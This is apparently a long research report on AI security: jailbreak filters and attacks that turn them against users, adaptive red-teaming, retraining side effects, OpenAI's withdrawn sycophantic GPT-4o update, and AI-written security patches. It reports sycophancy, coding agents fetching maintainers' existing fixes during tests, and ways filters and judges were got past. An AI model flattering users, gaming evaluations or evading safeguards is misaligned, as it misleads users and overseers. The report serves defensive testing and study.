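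The researchers measured only a small rise in refusals, but they used conversations from which other software had already removed inappropriate content. That software probably also removed many harmless requests that looked suspicious, the kind a stricter filter is most likely to block by mistake. Sharma and colleagues addressed such mistakes more directly by listing permitted topics in the constitution, such as common medicines and school chemistry, and generating harmless examples for them.

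### Turning the filter against users

Attackers can also use false positives to stop other people from using a service. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied attackers who insert a short text into a victim's requests so that the filter rejects them. In the most effective version, one such text made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of users' requests. The text could look harmless to a human reader.

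This attack requires considerable access. The attacker in that experiment knew the filter's weights, which Meta publishes, and needed a way to change the victim's requests. An attacker could do this by tampering with a prompt template, the standard text that an application adds to everything a user types. Attacking an agent may require less access, because agents routinely read emails and web pages from strangers. If the filter reads that material together with the user's request, a planted sentence could stop the whole task.

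Zhang and colleagues also consider attackers who corrupt a model's training data so that the model refuses ordinary requests. Rapid response could make this possible, because an attacker could submit fake jailbreaks that closely resemble a competitor's normal requests, hoping that the developer's automated system will learn to block them. The attack is hypothetical, but it is a good reason to have a person approve new training examples. Peng and colleagues warn more generally that attackers who know how the response system works may find ways to exploit it.

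A developer can test for this weakness by adding many short texts to ordinary requests and counting how often the filter blocks those requests. An operator might also reduce the damage by scoring everything together first and, if the filter blocks the request, identifying which document caused it and offering to continue without it. This would be safer than scoring each document separately and discarding only the suspicious one. Anthropic's older filters failed because each saw only part of the exchange.

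### Attackers who adapt

Testing a filter against a collection of known attacks is a poor substitute for testing it against someone who studies the filter and keeps trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

Developers often test filters against recorded attacks, which worked on earlier systems and may resemble the new filter's training data. If a filter stops 95% of attacks and the outcomes are independent, someone who tries 14 different wordings has a better than even chance of getting at least one through, even without learning from the failures.

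Nasr and colleagues tested several filters with attacking software that received the filter's score after each attempt, which most real services would never reveal. They also set no tight limit on computing power. These conditions may exaggerate how quickly an attacker would succeed. But people in their red-teaming competition, who had much less feedback, also broke every defence they were given, so the generous conditions alone don't explain the result.

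Anthropic's constitutional classifiers were not among the 12. Anthropic had already done much of what Nasr and colleagues recommend by telling its human attackers how the system worked and letting them adapt. Its results are therefore more convincing than a score on a fixed list, though they can't prove that no jailbreak exists. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, so their findings are a reason to keep the filter, continue retraining it, and add other protections.

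### Keeping an attack suite useful

Developers should hold out whole families of attacks for testing. If they randomly split prompts into training and test sets, nearly identical versions of one jailbreak will end up in both and inflate the score. Sharma and colleagues built a separate test of 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques they had not used to expand the training data. Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never been in the training data, which also keeps one person's habits from appearing in both sets.

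Developers can spoil a withheld test without training on it if they use its results to tune a filter. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of filters and chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. This probably made little difference, since equal weights did almost as well for their best pair. After dozens of such choices, though, a filter can perform much better on the test than on new attacks. Developers therefore need to move attack families they have already tested on into the regression suite and reserve new ones for the next test.

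People remain an important source of new attack families. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Automated attacks are cheap enough to run after every update, but human red-teaming is expensive, so it makes sense to save it for major changes and for filters that guard against the worst harms.

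Red-teamers should attack the complete product as well as the classifier. During Anthropic's 2025 bounty, one report initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. Testing the classifier alone would have missed that error.

Developers should sort the suite's harmless near-misses by subject so they can see whether refusals rise for nurses or chemists. When they add a new family of attacks, they should also add harmless requests in the same style. For example, attacks hidden in computer code should be paired with ordinary code that has unusual names and comments. Otherwise, the filter can pass the tests by blocking anything that looks like code.

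An old jailbreak may also fail after an update to the main model because the model now refuses it, whatever the filter does. Testers should run each attack with the filter on and off, and keep the two results separate. Sharma and colleagues removed prompts that got no harmful answer even from a model without safety training, since such prompts would have made any filter look better.

Testers also need a way to decide whether an answer is harmful. Researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, because a large test produces too many answers for people to read. Judges make mistakes that attackers can exploit, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. In Anthropic's bounty, many of the highest-scoring submissions succeeded by making the questions innocuous or the answers very long, so that the answers matched enough of the judge's checklist without being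 especially dangerous.

Changing the judge can also look like a change in the filter. Suppose the old judge labels 40 of 1,000 answers harmful and a new judge labels only 25 of the same answers harmful. If the developer updates the judge and the filter together, attack success may appear to fall from 4% to 2.5% even if the filter is no better. Developers should record the judge's exact version, instructions and passing score with every result, and save the answers so that both judges can grade them. Having people grade a few hundred answers will help show which judge is right when the two disagree.

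## Retraining a model as a fix

Developers can retrain a separate jailbreak filter without changing how the main model answers the requests that get through, but retraining the main model may change any of its answers. They often have to retrain the main model anyway, because when it follows instructions in a planted email, there is no faulty line of code to correct. In experiments on image classifiers and small language models, a defence against one risk often made another worse. In one well-documented case, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after its testing had missed a side effect.

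### Why a weight change spreads

A line of code runs only in certain circumstances. Wang's faulty lines in the Linux kernel ran when a program requested a tun device, so they could break a VPN but not a printer. A model's weights aren't separated by task in this way, and a language model may use many of the same weights to refuse a request for malware, translate a letter and complete someone's email address.

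Training software adjusts the weights in many small steps. It measures the model's errors on the training examples as a number called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly the opposite way. Suppose L_fix is the loss on the behaviour the developer wants to correct, and L_other is the loss on something else the model does. One step changes the second loss by roughly

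ΔL_other ≈ −η (∇L_fix · ∇L_other),

where ∇ stands for the gradient and η sets the size of the step. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product in brackets is positive and the step improves both behaviours. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the other behaviour gets worse. It stays about the same only if the gradients are at right angles, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that.

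A developer can limit the damage from retraining by mixing examples of normal use into the training data, or by penalising large departures from the old model. Both methods mainly protect the behaviours that the examples cover. Nobody can list all the behaviours that depend on a particular weight, the way a code reviewer can list the functions that call a changed function.

### Adversarial training and private data

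Adversarial training means training a model on attack inputs so that it resists them. Researchers developed it largely for image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. At each training step, the software looks for the small change to each image that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to give the right label anyway. OpenAI's retraining of its Atlas agent on successful prompt injections follows the same general idea.

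*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) investigated whether this defence exposes the training data. Its models are now old and small, so its numbers are only of historical interest, but the experiment is unusually clear. It used membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, correctly guessing that someone's record was included would reveal that they were a patient there.

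In the simplest version, the attacker gives the model an image and checks how confident it is in the correct label. High confidence suggests a training image. In a stronger version, the attacker first makes the kind of small change that the model was supposed to resist, and then checks the confidence. Song and colleagues drew half the images from the training set and half from a separate test set, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They defined the attacker's advantage as

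advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5),

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

| Image set | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, most exposed defended model | Increase in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) | 57.4% | 75.7% | 3.5 times |
| Yale Face (portraits) | 55.9% | 76.1% | 4.5 times |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.1% | 64.5% | 2 times |

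The CIFAR10 figures suggest where the leak comes from. The defended model withstood the small changes on 96.1% of its training images but only 46.6% of the test images. An attacker could therefore guess "training image" whenever the model withstood the change, and would be right about

(96.1% + 53.4%) / 2 ≈ 75%

of the time, almost as often as with the best attack in the table. On unaltered images, the same trick would work only about 56% of the time. The model had learned to resist attacks mainly around the examples it was trained on, and this difference is what gave them away. When Song and colleagues trained models to withstand larger changes, the leak grew.

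Three defences with a mathematical guarantee were an exception on Fashion-MNIST. They did not increase the leak, and the attacker did hardly better than chance. The defended models leaked less because they had fitted their training images poorly. They also labelled only 74% to 86% of new images correctly, compared with 92% for the undefended model.

An attacker needs the record and the model's confidence score, which many services don't reveal. Song and colleagues also gave the attacker the best possible cut-off for "high confidence". So the experiment is better evidence that the leak exists than of how often a real attacker could use it.

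### What other defences do

*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys the evidence for many such pairs of defences and risks, mostly in classifiers. The table gives some of the main findings. Differential privacy, in the third row, adds random noise during training to limit any single record's influence on the model.

| Defence | Risks that fell | Risks that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Adversarial examples | Membership inference, reconstruction of training records, uneven accuracy across classes |
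| Removing unusual training records | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data | Membership inference, inference of sensitive attributes, bias against minorities |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference, reconstruction of training records | Adversarial examples, uneven accuracy across groups |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Discrimination, inference of sensitive attributes | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, membership inference |

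Some of these results have exceptions. One study in the survey found that differential privacy can, with the right training settings, make a model more resistant to adversarial examples.

When developers delete unusual records and retrain the model, it memorises other records instead, and those become easier to identify by membership inference than before. This is surprising because unusual records are the easiest to identify, so deleting them ought to help.

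Duddu and colleagues conjecture that most of these side effects come from overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits if it does much better on its training data than on new data, and it memorises a record if its answer for that record depends heavily on having trained on it. The researchers list factors that influence both, such as the size of the model, and note whether each defence and each attack works better when a factor is higher or lower. If a defence increases a factor that an attack relies on, they predict that the attack will become easier.

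The predictions agree with most published results, but this isn't an independent test, since Duddu and colleagues built the method from the same literature. They also used it to make two new predictions and confirmed both by experiment, which is better evidence, though two is a small number. The method also relies on expert judgement when the factors disagree. Nobody has yet evaluated such interactions comprehensively, according to *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing them.

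### Side effects in language models

In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study on language models. They compared 32 defended models with the same models before the defence. Each defence targeted safety, privacy or fairness, and they measured how the other two changed. They made 18 of the defended models themselves and got the other 14 from the defences' developers. They excluded comparisons in which the risk was close to zero and barely changed, which left 166.

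The risk rose significantly in 83 of these and fell significantly in 45. The researchers emphasise the total, 77.1%, but the direction of the change matters more and differs sharply between the two groups. In their own 18 models, 42 risks rose and 37 fell. Among the published models, 41 rose and only eight fell. The safety defences that the researchers applied themselves reduced other risks in 17 cases and increased them in nine. Safety training may therefore improve privacy or fairness as a side effect, and a developer can't assume every defence does harm.

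Some of the changes that Meng and colleagues report as significant were only 2% or 3% of the original risk. They ran each test five times with the same prompts, so "significant" means that a change was larger than the model's random variation on those prompts.

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model. When the researchers applied one privacy unlearning method to a Llama model with a billion parameters, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose by 35.2% relative to its earlier level. Another privacy unlearning method reduced that share by 8.4% in the same model, so a defence's purpose is evidently not enough to predict its side effects.

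To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, the researchers picked four cases in which the defence had raised a risk and retrained the original models on school mathematics problems, with a similar amount of training. The mathematics training reduced the risk in two cases, including the Llama one. In the other two it raised the risk, but by less than the defence had (10.1% against 35.7%, and 19.9% against 56.3%). Some of the damage in those two cases may therefore come from retraining itself, so a developer who retrains a model on mathematics also has reason to repeat the security tests.

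A more localised change didn't prevent side effects either. One fairness method alters only the model components that its developers identified as a source of gender bias. In the larger of the two models that used this method, compliance with harmful requests rose by 62%.

Some of these effects showed up only in certain tests. After safety unlearning, a Mistral model was no more likely than before to answer direct requests for private information, but it gave 60.1% more correct email addresses under an attack that extracts memorised ones. A general-knowledge test would not have revealed the problem either, since none of the 18 models to which the researchers themselves applied defences lost more than 2.4 percentage points on a standard one.

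Meng and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. They looked for neurons, the small units inside the network, that pushed the two risks in opposite directions, and repeated the defence with the weights attached to those neurons held fixed. In five selected cases, this cancelled between 35% and 196% of the increase in the other risk. A figure above 100% means the risk ended up lower than before the defence. The method is promising, but it can't protect against a side effect that nobody has thought of, because the developer has to know which other risk to measure before looking for the neurons.

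The models in the study had between one and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. The researchers also left out filters, which might block some of the harmful answers in a real product. The study's percentages may therefore not apply to systems such as ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it agreed with users too much. The update was a change to the model's behaviour, not a security fix, but it is relevant here because OpenAI explained in detail how it got through testing, which developers rarely do.

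According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This kind of excessive agreement is usually called sycophancy.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, the reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

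OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave to the signals, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, against 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66.

If the main signal counts for only 60%, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Training now favours flattery, although nobody changed what either signal measures.

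Before release, OpenAI put the model through several kinds of test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality) | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
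| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the release process |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a release, but these focused on harm by malicious users. A sycophantic model harms people asking for ordinary advice, so it could pass these evaluations.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good measurements and its experts' vague unease. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because a company that delayed every release when someone disliked the tone would release very little. But this update fixed no urgent flaw, so OpenAI would have lost little by spending another week finding out what the experts had noticed.

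The A/B test was also much weaker evidence than it seemed, because one of its measurements was the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the developers had just trained the model to earn better ratings. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the same ratings then make it look better. Adding users to the trial would have made the result more precise but no less misleading. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, which fits this explanation.

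A direct test would have been simple to build. A tester could give the old and new versions the same weak business plan, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's. If only the new version praised the plan much more when it was presented as the user's, the test would have revealed the fault. OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't part of the release process.

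Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to that process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. In some cases, volunteers will try a new version first and give feedback. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to describe even small updates in future, along with their known limitations.

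Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had found OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The second account is still the company's own, and OpenAI published neither the test scores nor the size of the A/B test, so outsiders can't check how strong the positive signals were.

### Rolling back a model

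OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

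A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, so one decision can change it for everyone. To restore an earlier version, the developer needs the old weights, system prompt, settings and software, and enough computing capacity to run both versions during the switch. If the developer retrained a filter to suit the new model, as Anthropic's probe would require, it has to restore the old filter too.

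Rollback changes only future answers. Advice that users received over the weekend stayed in their chats, and they may already have acted on it. If a faulty agent has sent an email or saved a false note in its memory, restoring the old weights won't undo that. The operator has to find such traces separately, much as a Langflow operator has to replace stolen keys after installing the patch.

Retraining doesn't fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can take down the file, release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't delete those copies, so an attacker can keep using the vulnerable version. Some users will never hear about the correction, and those who built their own models from the faulty one will need to repeat that work. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and Meng and colleagues could still test defences on it long after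 newer versions had replaced it.

Open weights also rule out a real canary release, since the first public download is effectively a full release. The nearest substitute is to offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights only after a period of normal use, so that the developer can withdraw the model if a fault appears early. This delays access for people who need to run the model themselves, but the delay is probably worthwhile for a capable model, because a fault that takes OpenAI a day to reverse would be permanent in some copies of an open model.

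### Comparing one version with the next

A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models with the same two types of automated jailbreak and the same harmful requests, making 15,652 attempts on each model. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judging models rated the answer harmful. The success rate was 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% for the later Fable 5, and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

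The increase is far too large to be due to chance, but the models weren't tested under the same conditions. Franco tested the other two models months before Fable 5.1, and used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. If the new attacker was better, Fable 5.1 would look weaker than it is. Franco also reached the models through a hosted service, so it's impossible to distinguish changes in the weights from changes in any filters around them.

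Fable 5 did well partly because it often didn't reply. In one of the two attack types, it replied to only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that got a reply, the attack success rates were much closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. In the other attack type, Fable 5.1 did far worse than Fable 5 even among attempts that got a reply.

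Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, avoided the problem of a changing attacker by giving two generations of models the same 726 prompts. Professional red-teamers had written the prompts, half as text alone and half as text with images. People then rated how harmful the answers were.

| Older model → newer model | All prompts | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
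| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

The percentages are shares of attacks that succeeded. Ford and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the older models, elsewhere putting GPT-4o below 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 below 3%. With either set of figures, the newer GPT and Claude models did worse overall. Different people rated the two generations, so some of the rise could be due to stricter raters in the second group. Stricter rating is unlikely to explain all of the rise, because the same group gave the newer Pixtral and Qwen models better results than their predecessors had received.

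The newer GPT and Claude models also refused far fewer requests outright. Some of the increase may therefore be a side effect of reducing refusals of harmless requests, which users wanted. The models also came from different generations and differed in many ways, so neither study can isolate the effect of any single fix.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds that refusal behaviour varies less between generations of one model family than between families. On ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about social groups, the rate of harmful answers stayed below 0.12% from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.6% to 8.6%. A test on which every version gives almost no harmful answers can't show whether the newest one has become easier to jailbreak.

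A fair comparison would run the old and new versions side by side, with the same attacks, judges and filters, and would count refusals separately from harmless answers. It should also cover every kind of input the model accepts. Ford and colleagues' text-only prompts succeeded slightly less often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o, but their prompts with images succeeded three times as often. A developer who tested only text would have missed that increase and recorded an improvement.

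## Patches written by AI

Language models can also write security fixes for AI frameworks and other software. A model can produce a plausible patch in minutes for a few dollars. But in recent tests, between a fifth and two-fifths of the patches that passed every automated check were still wrong, so people have to review them, which takes far more effort than generating them.

### How a model writes and checks a patch

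A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs. Meta (2025), which built a test for such agents called AutoPatchBench, describes four steps in repairing a crash: studying the crash and the code, finding the root cause, changing the code and verifying the change. The agent usually starts with an input that crashes the program and a log of where the crash happened. After editing the code, it rebuilds the program and runs it on the same input. If the program still crashes, the agent reads the error message and tries again.

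In Meta's example, a program copies text into a space that holds eight characters, and longer text can run past the end into neighbouring memory. The patch copies at most seven characters and adds a marker for the end of the text. This stops the crash, but the program silently drops everything after the seventh character. That may be harmless in a log message, but in a login system it could make two long usernames look the same. Rerunning the input that caused the crash gives the same result in both cases, so somebody has to know what the text is used for to judge the patch.

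### More findings than people can check

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model to search their own software for vulnerabilities. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's 22 May update, reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

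| High- or critical-severity findings in the open-source scan | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real vulnerabilities among those assessed | 1,587 |
| Real, and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to have a patch | 75 |

The 530 include some reports that nobody had assessed, because some maintainers asked to receive them directly. Only 14% of the 530 had a patch. Anthropic notes that most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, and that it may have missed patches released without an advisory. But it also describes maintainers as overloaded. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

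Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the low number of patches "weird" and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. The 90-day period is a reasonable explanation for a count made in May, but outsiders had little to check it against. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't update its public ledger of disclosures until the project was almost five months old.

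An AI-written patch saves an overloaded maintainer from writing the fix, but the maintainer still has to decide whether the change is right. The number of proposed changes is also growing. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project in which the company's security engineers search open-source software with OpenAI's models. In the first week, they sent 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and filed 51 issues across 19 projects.

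Companies that own the code can move faster. Anthropic says its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, though it doesn't say how many of those patches later turned out to be wrong.

### The 1Password study

1Password, which makes a password manager, ran a large test of AI-written patches in 2026. Its researchers chose six recent vulnerabilities in open-source software, one each in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the Exim mail server, the ActiveMQ messaging system, and two AI tools, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. Fixing each one completely required changes to several files, functions or code paths. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

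Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, describe the set-up. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, and gave each model three ways of working: a single attempt, repeated attempts with an automated check, and free exploration of the code. They also wrote nine prompts for each flaw, some with wrong information about the cause or the fix. With 20 attempts per combination, this came to

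2 models × 6 flaws × 3 ways of working × 9 prompts × 20 = 6,480 attempts.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026, revised in October) reports the results of 6,080 attempts. The researchers excluded another 400 in which the model seemed to have looked for the existing fix.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
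| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

Some of the patches that changed behaviour rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones. Most of the patches in the last row are incomplete fixes. According to HeadTopics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, 51.5% of patches left the original flaw open and 4.5% added a new one, so about 2% must have done both.

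Incorrect guidance in the prompt cut the share of clean fixes by about half, from 31% of patches when the prompt contained only carefully checked, correct guidance to 15%. HeadTopics adds that models achieved 24.7% with no suggested fix and only 7.4% with a plausible but wrong one. Some models followed the wrong suggestion even after finding evidence against it themselves. A developer who is only guessing at the fix should therefore leave the guess out of the prompt.

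The benefit of correct guidance is less certain. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), the clean-fix rate with correct guidance was 65.0% in the August version of the paper. The figure is now 31%, and 1Password's revised page doesn't explain the change.

An attempt, including its automated check, cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. At the average success rate of 26%, a developer would pay roughly $8 to $11 for each clean fix, but would still need to find it among about four patches. 1Password's figures leave out the cost of that search, which is probably much higher.

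### Spring AI: escaping characters or replacing the evaluator

More than a third of the patches that closed a flaw were what 1Password calls fragile, meaning they blocked the path to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* puts robust fixes at 17% of all patches. That figure seems to count only clean fixes, since two-thirds of 26% is about 17%.

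One of the six vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-22738, let strangers run code on servers that used Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java. Spring programs can contain expressions, short formulas that a component called an evaluator evaluates while the program runs. Spring AI passed users' input to an evaluator that could run code.

A simplified, invented example shows why the models' patches were fragile. Suppose an application lets users search for documents by author, and builds an expression by putting the user's text between quotation marks. An attacker can type a quotation mark to end the text early, and the evaluator will treat whatever follows as part of the expression.

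Both models often tried to fix the real flaw by escaping certain characters, which means marking them so that the evaluator treats them as plain text. In the invented example, this would block an attack that relies on a quotation mark. But if users can also choose which field to search, and the application puts the field's name into the expression without quotation marks, an attacker can use that input without typing a quotation mark, and the patch doesn't help. Escaping chosen characters is a blocklist, with the same weakness as blocking Keras functions by name.

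According to 1Password, the correct fix was to replace the evaluator with one that can compare values but can't run arbitrary code. Hostile text from any input might then cause an error or a strange search result, but it wouldn't give the attacker control.

Both kinds of patch would pass a rerun of the proof of concept. To distinguish them, a tester could write a harmless expression that leaves a marker if the evaluator runs it, then try it in every input that reaches the evaluator. The tester should also run the expressions that existing applications use, since a restricted evaluator may reject some of them.

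### How far to trust the 26%

1Password used the same two models to grade the thousands of patches they had written. Each model graded its own patches in a fresh session and also graded the other's. The researchers averaged the two sets of grades and reviewed disagreements themselves.

flyingpenguin's post is a hostile attack on 1Password, but it draws useful details from the later sections of the August paper. The automated grade matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. There were five possible grades, so some mismatches may have been about whether a patch changed the program's behaviour, not whether it closed the flaw. Still, this is a poor level of agreement for a study whose main results are percentages.

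The graders also treated the maintainers' fixes as correct. For Copy Fail, the Linux flaw, the maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in the next change. The graders had only the faulty version to compare with. Of 783 AI patches for this flaw, 248 contained the same error, and the graders noticed it in 24. If the other 224 all count as new vulnerabilities, the share of patches that added one rises from 4.5% to about 8%. Qi and colleagues warn researchers that code that has just received a fix may still be vulnerable.

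The graders made a similar mistake with the Chrome flaw, in which the program kept using memory it had already released. About 40% of the patches with the right general design moved the error to another part of the code without removing it, and the graders marked many of these patches as clean.

flyingpenguin concludes that 1Password's figures are false. But both mistakes made the AI patches look better than they were, so correcting them would strengthen the study's warning. The graders may also have failed some good patches, perhaps because those differed from the maintainers' version. Without knowing how often that happened, nobody can say whether the true share of clean fixes is above or below 26%.

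Even if every patch was graded correctly, 26% would not be a general success rate, because the 6,080 patches covered only six flaws, which the researchers picked because they were hard to fix. Success varied considerably between flaws, and the average also depends on how many prompts contained wrong information. The models ran with default settings and cost limits, and 1Password accepts that its constraints may have limited the coding agents' performance. Both companies have since released newer models.

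1Password used the paper to launch a research unit, so it benefited from a striking result. Some of the paper's critics also have interests. Trail of Bits, which published a rebuttal in September, works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, and the paper criticises two patches from that project.

*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticizes the FLAWED paper for arithmetic errors and for neglecting earlier research, including Meta's AutoPatchBench. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, also notes that the paper's "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry. These are fair criticisms of the scholarship, but they don't establish the correct percentages.

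The study also doesn't compare AI patches with human-written ones. The failure rates given earlier for human-written fixes can't be used for this comparison because they come from patches that developers had already reviewed and released, mostly for easier flaws.

### Better results on other flaws

Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech, reached the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities automatically. The team's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tests ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from that final. The organisers had planted the flaws in 24 real open-source projects. Each agent received an input that caused the crash and had up to three attempts to produce a patch that compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash. The researchers reviewed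 all 630 results by hand.

The best combination fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, or 71%. In 2025, Claude Code with an older model fixed 33, or 52%. Some patches passed every automated check but were still wrong: about a fifth of those that passed for the best combination, and about two-fifths for the weakest.

Researchers at Northwestern University found a similar gap with real bugs, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). They collected 112 security bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests the maintainers added when they fixed each one. The newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time.

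| Study | Flaws | Seemed fixed | Correct | How the researchers judged correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 6 real ones, chosen for complex fixes | Not comparable | 26% | Mostly grades from two language models |
| Northwestern | 112 real ones | About 90% | About 61% | Maintainers' tests |
| Team Atlanta, best combination | 63 planted ones | About 89% | About 71% | Review by people |

Team Atlanta's agents worked on easier flaws and had accurate crash reports and feedback after failed attempts. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 26% and 71%, so a developer whose flaw spans several files can expect results well below 71%.

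The Northwestern team also found that some agents looked up existing fixes. One agent searched the web and fetched the maintainers' fix within its first four actions. Another copied an earlier fix from the project's history almost line for line. Searching the history is good practice in ordinary maintenance, but a newly discovered flaw may have no earlier fix to copy, so test scores that include such cases are too high. Other parts of the set-up made scores too low. Telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

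*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) is an older study, now mainly of historical interest. It used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in software projects, most of which aren't security flaws. Across more than 20,000 of these problems, Llama 3.3 introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the human developers did, according to another copy of the study, titled *Are LLM Patches Secure*.

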